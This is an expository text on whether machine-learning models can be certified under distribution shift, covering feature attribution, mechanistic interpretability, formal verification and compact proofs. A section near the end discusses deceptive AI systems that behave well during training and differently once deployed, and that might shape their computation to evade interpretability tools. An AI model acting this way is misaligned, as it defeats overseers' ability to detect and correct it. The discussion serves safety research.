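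An ensemble of many trees has so many overlapping branches that finding an exact answer takes too much computation, so Wei and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds that get closer together the longer the search runs. For neural networks, they discuss possible approaches and the remaining obstacles.

Maximum deviation measures disagreement between a model and its trusted reference, and that disagreement may or may not be error. When the definition of sepsis changed, both could have been out of date even if they agreed perfectly. A large deviation may also mean that the new model has found something useful. Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, and consider which patients it occurs for as informative as its size.

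Finding out what went wrong after a shift depends less on whether people can read the model. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) split a loss of accuracy into parts without looking inside the model. In one of their examples, a model that predicts employment was 70 percent accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. Their method compares errors on a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to the kinds of people who are common in both states.

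Suppose a sepsis model errs on 2 percent of younger patients and 12 percent of older patients at its original hospital, and on 4 and 14 percent of those groups at a new hospital. With each hospital's usual age mix, the model's overall error rate rises from 5 to 11 percent. The shared distribution is half younger and half older patients.

1. Moving from the home age mix to the shared one, with the home error rates, raises the error from 5 to 7 percent.
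2. Switching to the new hospital's error rates raises it to 9 percent.
3. Moving to the new hospital's age mix raises it to 11 percent.

So four of the six points come from the age mix and two from a changed relation. The method needs some outcome data from the new hospital, but it works equally well for a points score and a neural network.

### Many models for one dataset

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the most influential case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that any explanation of a black-box model must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly accurate one could replace the model. She also argued that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, at least on tables of meaningful features. Her main example was COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts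 use to predict reoffending, which may use more than 130 pieces of information. In data from a Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

The comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues gives some support to her view on accuracy. Without a shift, their additive model ranked 11th of 29 methods on 100 regression datasets and 7th of 32 on the classification datasets, slightly behind the best black boxes. However, the model's developers ran the test themselves.

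Rudin's explanation for why a simple, accurate model so often exists draws on the *Rashomon effect*, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). The effect is that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. For instance, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression. Many of the resulting models may come within 1 percent of the lowest error, and they can differ in which variables matter. Rudin reasoned that such a large set of good models is likely to include a readable one.

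Having many equally accurate models to choose from is also a problem under distribution shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracies varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated photos. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce several different models that do about equally well on the ordinary test.

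Readable models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model with two constants, an infection rate $\beta$ and a recovery rate $\gamma$. In the first weeks, cases grow in proportion to $e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$, so early data determine only the difference between the constants. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ per day, the epidemic eventually infects 80 percent of the population. With 0.5 and 0.4, the early curve looks the same but only 37 percent become infected. The two versions are equally simple and readable. Readability still helps, because a doctor can choose between them by comparing the constants with knowledge from outside the dataset. The first version implies that patients stay infectious for ten days on average, and the second implies two and a half.

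### Inputs without a meaning of their own

This kind of check requires inputs that mean something to a person, such as age, lactate or the number of past offences, rather than single pixels or sound samples. A sparse rule based on an X-ray's pixels would be inaccurate and hardly more readable than a network. The evidence in this section has the same limit. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues excluded images and audio because their individual inputs lack meaning, and Dimitriadis and colleagues created their shifts only in tables of numbers. Rudin restricts her claim about accuracy in a similar way, though she also points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

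A neural network could turn the X-ray into named findings, such as "fluid in the left lung", and a readable score could be computed from those. The score is easy to check, but the findings come from a black box. If a new scanner makes the network detect fluid that isn't there, the score will include that error even though its arithmetic is correct. The sparsity theorem doesn't address such errors either, because it takes the features as given.

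### When a readable model imitates a black box

Some hospitals will want to keep the black box and get their assurance from a readable copy. Suppose a vendor supplies a small decision tree $g$ that gives the same answer as its black box $b$ on 99 percent of the home hospital's records. Doctors read and approve the tree, and the hospital obtains a certificate that $g$ errs on at most 2 percent of patients at the new hospital. As in the earlier check against a certified predictor, the black box's error rate there is at most the tree's 2 percent plus the rate at which the two models disagree on the *new* patients. The vendor measured the 1 percent disagreement on the old patients, so it does not justify a bound of 3 percent. "Cat" and "cat XOR yellow pixel" agreed on every training photo but disagreed on every photo after the shift. If a tenth of the new patients are children, whom the home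 hospital never treated, and the adults resemble the home patients, the two models may disagree on as many as 10.9 percent of patients. The bound for the black box is then about 13 percent.

The argument also needs the two models to agree on the new inputs. The hospital can check this on its own records, but it has to check again after the next shift. A claim about every input is even harder to transfer from the tree to the black box. If a higher lactate value never lowers the tree's predicted risk, it may still lower the black box's prediction for some patients, even if the two models agree on 99.9 percent of new cases. A limit on the maximum deviation between the models would cap the size of any such violation, but exact methods exist only for models that are already simple.

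The hospital could also accept an answer only when the two models agree and send the other patients to a doctor. An accepted answer can be wrong only if the tree is wrong, so at most 2 percent of all patients receive a wrong automatic answer, no matter how the black box behaves on unfamiliar inputs. But every accepted answer is the tree's answer, and the black box only decides which patients see a doctor.

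## What explanations of a black-box model can certify

A readable copy has to imitate the black box on every patient, but many explanation tools explain only one prediction at a time. Two widely used ones, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, 2016) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations, 2017), work with any model the user can run.

### One patient explained twice

Suppose a black box predicts the risk of sepsis from a lactate reading and whether the pulse is fast. The doctors can't see the rule it has learned. Under that rule, the lactate part of the risk is zero up to a reading of 1, rises steadily to 40 percent at 2, and then falls steadily to 20 percent at 4. A fast pulse adds 10 percentage points. The risk may fall after 2 because the home hospital gave antibiotics at once to patients with the highest readings, much as it sent asthma patients to intensive care.

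At the home hospital, readings are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and patients have a fast pulse exactly when their reading is above 2. A doctor uses LIME to find out why the model predicts a 40 percent risk for a patient with a reading of 3 and a fast pulse.

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the patient, with lactate a little above or below 3 and sometimes with a normal pulse.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
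3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the patient.
4. Fit a linear formula to the black box's outputs. Here it is 60 minus 10 times the lactate reading, plus 10 for a fast pulse.

According to this formula, one more unit of lactate would lower the patient's risk by 10 points.

SHAP instead divides up the gap between this patient's risk and the home hospital's average risk of 25 percent. It uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The program keeps some of the patient's values, fills in the others from randomly chosen home patients, and averages the black box's outputs.

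| Values kept from the patient | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Lactate only | 35% |
| Fast pulse only | 30% |
| Both | 40% |

If the program adds lactate first, the risk goes from 25 to 35. If it adds lactate second, the risk goes from 30 to 40. Lactate's contribution is 10 points either way, and the pulse's is 5. In general, with $p$ inputs and $v(T)$ for the average output when the program keeps the set of values $T$, input $j$ receives

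$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni j} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big(v(T\cup\{j\}) - v(T)\big),$$

which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the program could add the inputs.

### What a fidelity score measures

LIME's *fidelity* is how closely its formula matches the black box on the altered copies, with the nearest copies counting most. If every copy has a lactate reading between 2 and 4, the match in this example is perfect. But for a patient with a reading of 1 and a normal pulse, the formula gives a risk of 50 percent and the black box gives zero. The score doesn't reflect this mismatch because no copy had a reading near 1. Fidelity also measures only agreement with the black box, so it can be perfect even if the black box is wrong about every patient.

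Some of the altered copies describe patients who don't exist. Nobody at the home hospital has a lactate reading near 3 and a normal pulse, yet LIME needs such copies to separate the two inputs, and SHAP creates them when it combines this patient's lactate with someone else's pulse. The black box's outputs for these copies are a by-product of training on other patients. Suppose a second black box ignores the pulse and instead adds the pulse's 10 points when lactate is above 2. It agrees with the first on every home patient, but SHAP attributes 15 points to lactate and none to the pulse.

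That difference is useful to know, since the two black boxes will give different outputs at a hospital where pulse and lactate no longer go together. But the difference depends entirely on outputs that no test on home patients has checked. Another version of SHAP avoids impossible patients by filling in missing values only from home patients who share the values it has kept. It gives each input 7.5 points for both black boxes, so it can't distinguish the one that uses the pulse from the one that doesn't. People have also produced harmless-looking explanations for harmful models.

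### Two models with the same attributions

In a third black box, every unit of lactate adds 10 points of risk and a fast pulse adds another 10. For the patient with a reading of 3 and a fast pulse, all four averages in the table are the same as for the original black box, so the SHAP values are again 10 points for lactate and 5 for the pulse. But one more unit of lactate would raise this patient's risk by 10 points in the third model and lower it by 10 in the original.

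Suppose a doctor uses some rule to decide from SHAP values whether more lactate would raise the risk, and the rule gives "yes" with probability $q$ for these values. It is right about the third model with probability $q$ and about the original with probability $1-q$. Its average accuracy over the two models is therefore 50 percent, the same as a coin toss.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, under four conditions, the same problem affects a whole family of methods.

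- The method is *complete*: the attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- The method is *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.
- The baseline includes some values outside the range around the input that the user is asking about.
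- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain a wide range of functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

SHAP satisfies the first two, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline. For a model that is a sum of functions $f_j$, the two properties leave only one possible attribution:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big].$$

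The attribution depends on the curve's height at the patient's value and on its average. The curve can therefore take any shape near that value without changing the attribution, as long as its height there stays the same and changes further away restore the average. The result rules out any general procedure that uses only the attributions to predict, better than guessing, whether an input matters locally or in which direction it pushes the output. Increasing an input with a positive attribution may lower the output, and an input with a zero attribution may still affect it.

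Users do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem concerns the worst pair of models, and the methods may do better on real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested average performance, over randomly chosen polynomials and on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that the methods can fail there too. Simpler methods were often more reliable for questions about small changes. LIME, for instance, distinguishes the original black box from the third one, because it gives lactate a slope of −10 in the original and +10 in the third.

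Their remedy is to state the question precisely and then run the model many times. To test whether more lactate ever lowers the predicted risk, the new hospital can take 3,000 of its own patients at random, raise each one's lactate reading by half a unit and compare the model's two outputs. If the predicted risk never falls, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that it would fall for at most 0.1 percent of such patients. The test requires no patient outcomes and no explanation of the model. It certifies only what the model does, and a doctor still has to judge whether more lactate *should* raise the risk.

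### Explanations built to survive a shift

Fidelity can also be measured for an explanation of the whole model, as the share of cases in which the explanation and the black box give the same answer. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, point out that even perfect fidelity can be lost when the distribution shifts. If two input variables always rise and fall together, an explanation that uses only one of them has perfect fidelity to a black box that uses only the other. If the variables become independent, and each is high half the time, the explanation and the black box agree in only 50 percent of cases.

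Their method looks for the explanation $E$ that best matches the black box $B$ after the worst shift in a chosen set $\Delta$:

$$\min_{E}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ measures disagreement, and $\Delta$ contains changes that are limited both for each input and in total. The method minimises an upper bound on this quantity that allows each case its own worst change. A small value gives a modest guarantee. If the two predicted risks differ by at most 3 points on average under these worst changes, then changing one input by an allowed amount shifts the two risks by amounts that differ by at most 6 points on average. An explanation that relies on the wrong one of two linked inputs would fail this requirement.

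Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on a neural network, using three datasets that each came from two places. They built explanations on data from one place and measured fidelity on data from both. To explain the whole network with LIME or SHAP, they chose a few representative cases and applied to each input the formula of the representative nearest to it.

| Explanation | Bail (two states) | School graduation (two districts) | Diabetes (two counties) |
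|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| One robust logistic regression | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| Several robust sets of rules | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

The robust explanations lost far less fidelity, but the logistic regression that stayed at 57 percent was stable mainly because it had never matched the network well. Even the best explanation for diabetes disagreed with the network on 22 percent of patients in the second county. By the previous section's argument about readable copies, a certified error bound for that explanation would apply to the network only with 22 percentage points added.

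The limited changes in $\Delta$ are also a guess about what will change in the next move, and two counties may differ in ways that $\Delta$ does not include. A hospital can check the result on its own records before it has any outcome data.

### Changing explanations as an alarm

If a model's explanations change when its inputs do, that change might serve as a warning. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the original distribution and for new cases, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the model is using its inputs in the same way as before.

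Comparing SHAP values has two advantages over comparing the inputs one at a time. In one experiment, two inputs were independent in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, while each input's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 cases from each dataset, standard tests on the separate inputs detected no shift, but the SHAP values clearly differed. In another experiment, only an irrelevant input shifted, and the SHAP values rightly stayed the same. Comparing all the inputs jointly would catch the changed correlation but would also raise a false alarm over the irrelevant input.

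Mougan and colleagues used 2014 census data from California to train a model that predicts who commutes for more than 20 minutes. Among the places they tested with 2018 data, the detector found the largest change in Puerto Rico. Citizenship was the input that contributed most to that change, which gives an analyst a lead to investigate.

Mougan and colleagues say that the method can't detect a changed relation between inputs and answers, and can't predict a loss of accuracy. The method can also miss a harmful covariate shift. The pulse-only rule from the previous section failed at the new hospital although the distribution of pulse hadn't changed. Its SHAP values wouldn't change either, so the method wouldn't raise an alarm. It avoids false alarms by ignoring inputs that the model doesn't use, but those inputs can still matter for the patient.

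### Looking inside the network

All these methods treat the model as a function that someone can run. *Mechanistic interpretability* instead studies the computation inside a network, such as which units respond to which inputs and how later layers use the result. The main reason to study this computation is that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025, *You Are What You Eat*).

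An extreme case is a pair of networks, one that learned "cat" and one that learned "cat XOR yellow top-left pixel". A single photo with a yellow top-left pixel would tell them apart, but only if somebody thought to try one. An inspector who found a connection from that pixel to the answer would know what to try.

It is hard to tell whether such a finding is real. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and they had deliberately left out the standard correction for this.

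Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has the same problem. They collect reports of convincing explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Heat maps of important pixels can still look sensible after the weights are scrambled. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that a person can name, also find such features in random networks. Researchers have also found *circuits*, small parts of a network that seem to carry out a task, in random networks.

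In their own demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's internal activity. It predicted whether a review was positive better than chance, probably because even random weights produce different activity for different words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible". A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in the network's activity, but not that the network has learned to extract it or uses it.

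The proposed safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

A small $\hat p$ means that random weights rarely do as well. With the 20 copies used in the experiments, the smallest possible $\hat p$ is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold.

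- *Sentiment of film reviews.* Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.
- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers passed the test, and the effects were much smaller than a comparison with guessing had suggested.
- *Locations of places.* Probes tried to read latitude and longitude off a small language model's activity for place names. The final layers clearly beat the random copies.

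The test removes false findings and leaves some genuine ones, but Méloux and colleagues call it a very low bar. They worry more that several incompatible explanations often fit the same observations. Suppose a network contains one path that relies on lactate and another that relies on pulse, and either path alone reproduces the network's answers at the home hospital. A circuit with just one of these paths, whichever it is, passes every check there. The two possible circuits make different predictions for the new hospital, and no observation from the home hospital favours either.

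Méloux and colleagues cite studies consistent with this worry, in which circuits, grammar probes and sparse autoencoder features failed to generalize to new tasks or inputs.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a stated set of questions about the network, such as how switching off a given unit changes the output. The explanation's error is then an average over those questions, which researchers can estimate within a margin. If an explanation correctly predicts the effect of 950 out of 1,000 randomly chosen interventions, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true success rate between 90.7 and 99.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This margin applies to interventions and inputs drawn in the same way, so it depends on the i.i.d. assumption as much as a margin from testing the network's answers does.

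### Inspection before deployment

Some failures might depend on inputs that nobody can produce for a test. Filan (2020), in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody had found. A powerful AI system could behave well throughout training and differently once it saw the factors, because it would then know that it was no longer in training. Filan also gives more ordinary reasons why training can't cover deployment: the world is hard to simulate, a system can change the situations it meets, and people adapt their behaviour to exploit it.

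He therefore wants developers to inspect a network before they release it and determine whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. This would require a mechanistic understanding of the network and a theory of which internal structures are dangerous. He imagines tools that output "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", much like the learners that may decline to predict. He considers it an open question how often the tools would have to output "don't know".

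Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to Filan that the research was worthwhile but doubted, mainly because of its cost, that it would prevent disasters in this way. Researchers had spent several years on a single image classifier and were perhaps getting close to understanding it. Shah roughly estimated that the network cost \$50 to train and \$2.5 million to understand. Filan expected later efforts to be cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for.

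They also disagreed about whether developers could train networks to be easier to read. Filan cited work on the Rashomon effect as a sign that readable networks exist among the accurate ones. Shah replied that the existence of many accurate networks doesn't mean that readable ones are easy to find. He pointed to one attempt to train networks that a small decision tree could imitate. On a speech-sound task, the network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

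Shah thought training itself might provide more assurance than Filan allowed, for example if a capable adversary searched for inputs that make the system fail and found none. Filan answered that such an adversary would need to see inside the system to know where to search. Filan seems right about inputs like the factors of RSA-2048, which no search of ordinary inputs would reach, but it doesn't follow that inspecting the system would reveal the danger.

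In 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, criticised the argument that only interpretability can provide reliable safeguards against deceptive AI systems, which behave well in tests while pursuing other aims. Many researchers had argued that such a system can fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Nanda had believed a version of this himself, but he now thinks that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a higher standard than interpretability.

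The main difficulty is proving that a network has no mechanism for deception. Researchers can check the evidence for a mechanism they find, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one. Current tools explain only part of what a network does, and a network may contain many small, messy rules alongside its tidy ones. Nobody knows whether understanding 99 percent of it would be enough. Researchers also have no known correct account of a network's computation to check their explanations against, and a capable system might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools miss it.

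Nanda tentatively takes "high reliability" to mean roughly a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the rule of three, showing directly that a detector misses at most 0.1 percent of deceptive systems would require testing it on about 3,000 known deceptive systems without a miss. The result would apply to a new system only if it came from the same population, and a system more capable than all those tested is an obvious case of distribution shift.

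Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. If behavioural tests miss 10 percent of deceptive systems and an internal probe misses 20 percent, the two together miss 2 percent, provided their failures are independent. If the probe misses every system that the tests miss, adding it catches no more of them. Nanda's case for using both relies on the two methods failing for different reasons, which is plausible but would need testing.

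Filan and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Filan wrote that the necessary information might be impossible to extract in a reasonable time, and Nanda says that he can't predict what large numbers of automated researchers might discover. Nanda's argument is the better guide to what anyone can certify now. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to go further and estimate a model's behaviour from its internal structure, but its planned estimate also uses a description of the relevant input distribution.

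### Whether trust requires an explanation

Shen (2022) goes further in *Trust in AI*, claiming that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in a model, whereas the ability to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient. Shen takes trust to mean predicting that the model will fulfil a *contract*, which specifies a task, a distribution of inputs and a standard of success. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, because the machines have performed well.

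Earlier results support both parts of the claim about interpretability. A held-out test works on a black-box model, and the line fitted to a square law was easy to interpret but predicted poorly outside the range of the data it was fitted to.

Shen derives the claim that running the model is sufficient from the definitions, since a person who can run the model on any data can measure whether it fulfils the contract. But access to a model doesn't provide data on next year's patients or their outcomes. Shen accepts that when the contract's data are out of reach, people have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, which can take enormous effort. Trying every input is rarely feasible. With 100 yes-or-no measurements, a computer that tested a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years, and this would produce every output without showing which were correct.

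Running the model is not always necessary either. A few subtractions in the previous section gave the largest gap between two points scores, without any patient data. Shen grants that reading can be enough for simple models and contracts, but argues that it becomes less adequate as they grow more complex. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in a program that he had proved correct but not tried.

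Shen's list of evidence about models includes an analysis of an image classifier, which found that it used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. This explanation suggests that the classifier will report sauce in pictures of spoons without any, and miss sauce when there is no spoon. Neither prediction is guaranteed, since attributions can mislead and the classifier may use other clues, but anyone can test both by taking photographs.

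An ordinary test could miss the problem. If one photo in 1,000 shows a spoon without sauce, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and getting all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the measured error. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on spoons can photograph 100 without sauce. Suppose the classifier gets 80 of them wrong. On a cutlery shop's website, where perhaps half the photos show a spoon and no sauce, this fault alone would cause an error rate of about 40 percent. The classifier may also rely on white plates, but someone would have to suspect this and photograph some empty ones to find out.

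## Proofs about the network itself

*Formal verification* aims to produce proofs that stay valid under any shift within a stated set of inputs. If such a proof covered every photo that contains a white plate, nobody would need to suspect white plates. However, someone has to describe the set in terms of the network's inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values amount to a white plate.

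### Two neurons by hand

Suppose a tiny network scores patients from a lactate reading $x_1$ between 2 and 4 and a pulse measure $x_2$ that runs from 0 (normal) to 1 (very fast). It has two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

The hospital sends home anyone with a score below −1.5 and wants a proof that no patient in these ranges scores that low. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, carries the ranges through the network one step at a time.

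1. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 2 and 5, and the difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between 1 and 4.
2. Neither can be negative, so both units pass their inputs through unchanged.
3. The score is therefore at least $2-4=-2$ and at most $5-1=4$.

The proof fails because the lower limit is below −1.5, even though no patient has a score of −2. Such a score would require a lactate of 2 in one unit and 4 in the other. Interval bounds do not account for both units receiving the same lactate reading.

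Splitting the lactate range in two gives a tighter bound. For lactate between 2 and 3, $h_1$ is at least 2 and $h_2$ is at most 3, so the score is at least −1. For lactate between 3 and 4, $h_1$ is at least 3 and $h_2$ is at most 4, so the score is again at least −1. Together, these bounds prove the claim for every combination of readings in the original ranges, at any hospital and however often each combination occurs. A more precise verifier tracks formulas instead of ranges, which gives $y = (x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$, and this is never negative.

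In larger networks, many units could be either on or off, and each of them can double the number of cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers verified exactly have 300 hidden units each, which allows up to $2\times10^{90}$ cases. Verification was feasible only because the software could rule out most cases early. Levy and Perl noted that exact methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Looser bounds take less computation, but the looseness in each layer's bounds carries into the next layer's.

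Two papers from 2026 report narrow proofs at the scale of pretrained language models. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), earlier methods that track sets of inputs had not reached that scale, even for proofs about a model's outputs. The paper's method converts one text to the numbers that the network works with and bounds what an internal mechanism does when those numbers change slightly. Few of the altered inputs correspond to actual text.

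*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) examines how a model the size of GPT-2 chooses the closing quotation mark or bracket that matches an opening one. Somani removed a standard component from the trained model, replaced some of its attention heads (units that move information between words) with short programs, and had a logic solver check the result. For quotation marks, a version with three internal connections passed the check. For brackets, the extracted mechanism was exact only if it kept all 144 heads. Somani stresses that the proofs apply only to the altered model and to declared inputs. Extending them to the original model would require a separate argument that the two agree, as it would for a readable copy of a black box.

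### A vote under random noise

*Randomized smoothing* gives a proof about every input near a given one for a network of any size, and requires only the ability to run it. The user adds random noise to a photo many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. This vote, rather than the network's single answer, becomes the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the winning answer, the vote has the same winner for every photo within a distance of

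$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share $p$ of the curve's area below it. The distance between two photos is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 99 percent vote for "cat", the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$.

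1. The noisy copies of a photo form a cloud around it. Changing the photo moves the whole cloud by the same amount.
2. Of all classifiers with a 99 percent vote for "cat", the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with "cat" on one side and another answer on the other.
3. If 99 percent of the cloud is on the "cat" side, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the original photo.
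4. Until the centre of the cloud crosses it, more than half the copies still get the answer "cat".

The vote is an estimate from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three implies with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is at least 99.7 percent, which gives a radius of 1.37. The method also lowers accuracy, because the network has to classify very grainy photos. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was provably right on 49 percent of test images under every change smaller than 0.5.

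Smoothing can distinguish the two rules that fitted the same photos of cats and dogs. Turning the top-left pixel from red to yellow raises its green value from 0 to 1, a distance of 1. If a network has learned "cat" and classifies 99 percent of the noisy copies of a red-pixel photo as "cat", its radius is 1.16, which covers the change. Another network might have learned "cat XOR yellow pixel" and treat the pixel as yellow once its green value passes 0.5. The noise pushes green past 0.5 in 16 percent of copies, so at most 84 percent are classified as "cat" and the radius is at most 0.5, the distance at which this network's answer flips.

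The user learns this from a red-pixel photo alone, which an ordinary test could not show. But the proof shows only which rule the network follows. The user still needs knowledge about cats to know that a yellow pixel *shouldn't* change the answer.

### How small the certified changes are

A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each value by 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level on a scale from 0 to 255. Brightening the whole photo by one grey level is a change of 1.52, which is outside the certified set. Raising every value by 0.1, as different lighting might, is a change of 39.

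Researchers chose such sets to model attackers who look for changes too small for a person to notice. The sets suit that purpose, but moving to a new hospital or camera changes nearly every input value by more than they allow. A verifier can use a better set if there is a formula for the natural change. For example, a single number describes any brightness setting between half and double, but nobody has a formula for how scans differ between hospitals.

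Each of these sets surrounds one input, whereas the balls in Weber and colleagues' certificates surround a whole distribution. Each new scan therefore gets its own radius, which the new hospital can compute without waiting for outcomes. A large radius shows that the diagnosis is stable, but not that it is correct. If a new scanner causes the network to report fluid in every lung, the wrong diagnosis may well get 99 percent of the vote.

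### Shorter proofs through understanding

If a network has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works internally makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the roughly 17 million possible inputs.

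A person can describe how the networks solve the task. A transformer's *attention* gives each item in the input a weight and mixes the items in those proportions. In these networks, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the output is the number with the largest share of the mix. If the input is 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53 percent of the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

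This description lets a proof skip most inputs. One strategy checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses them to bound the rest. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
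|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the description of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on what is left over | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the network made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it could guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by another 25 points, although the networks were as accurate as before. The leftover parts have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for every way in which they could combine. If 100 leftovers each shift a result by at most one unit in a random direction, the total is typically about 10 units. Without a proof that they don't all push the same way, the bound has to allow for 100. Gross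 and colleagues identify this build-up as a key challenge.

The 95.3 percent guarantee is an average over all inputs, weighted equally. It leaves up to 790,000 sequences on which the network might fail, and those could be the ones a user needs. If the shift is known, one can calculate a new bound without new data, because the method extends easily to other input distributions. Each input also has an agreed right answer, which is not true of sepsis.

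Later work has stayed with small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives compact proofs for networks that combine two rearrangements of four or five objects. With five objects there are 14,400 possible inputs, so one could also check the network by running it on all of them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write proofs by hand as the main obstacle to larger models. It explores whether features that a second network extracts automatically could replace this manual work, but leaves a formal proof for part of its model to future work.

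### Explanations that may turn out wrong

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that strict proof won't work for large networks. The center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the difficulty is proving that something has *no* structure. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because the digits look random, but nobody has proved it. A proof about a large network would need many facts of this kind, for example that no obscure unit cancels the effect of an important one.

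ARC proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. Such an explanation gives a best estimate that treats parts of the network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the largest-of-four networks, these estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. However, an estimate may change when someone points out another connection. For example, an explanation of the network that learned "cat XOR yellow pixel" could omit the connection from that pixel and give a confident prediction that a yellow pixel has no effect.

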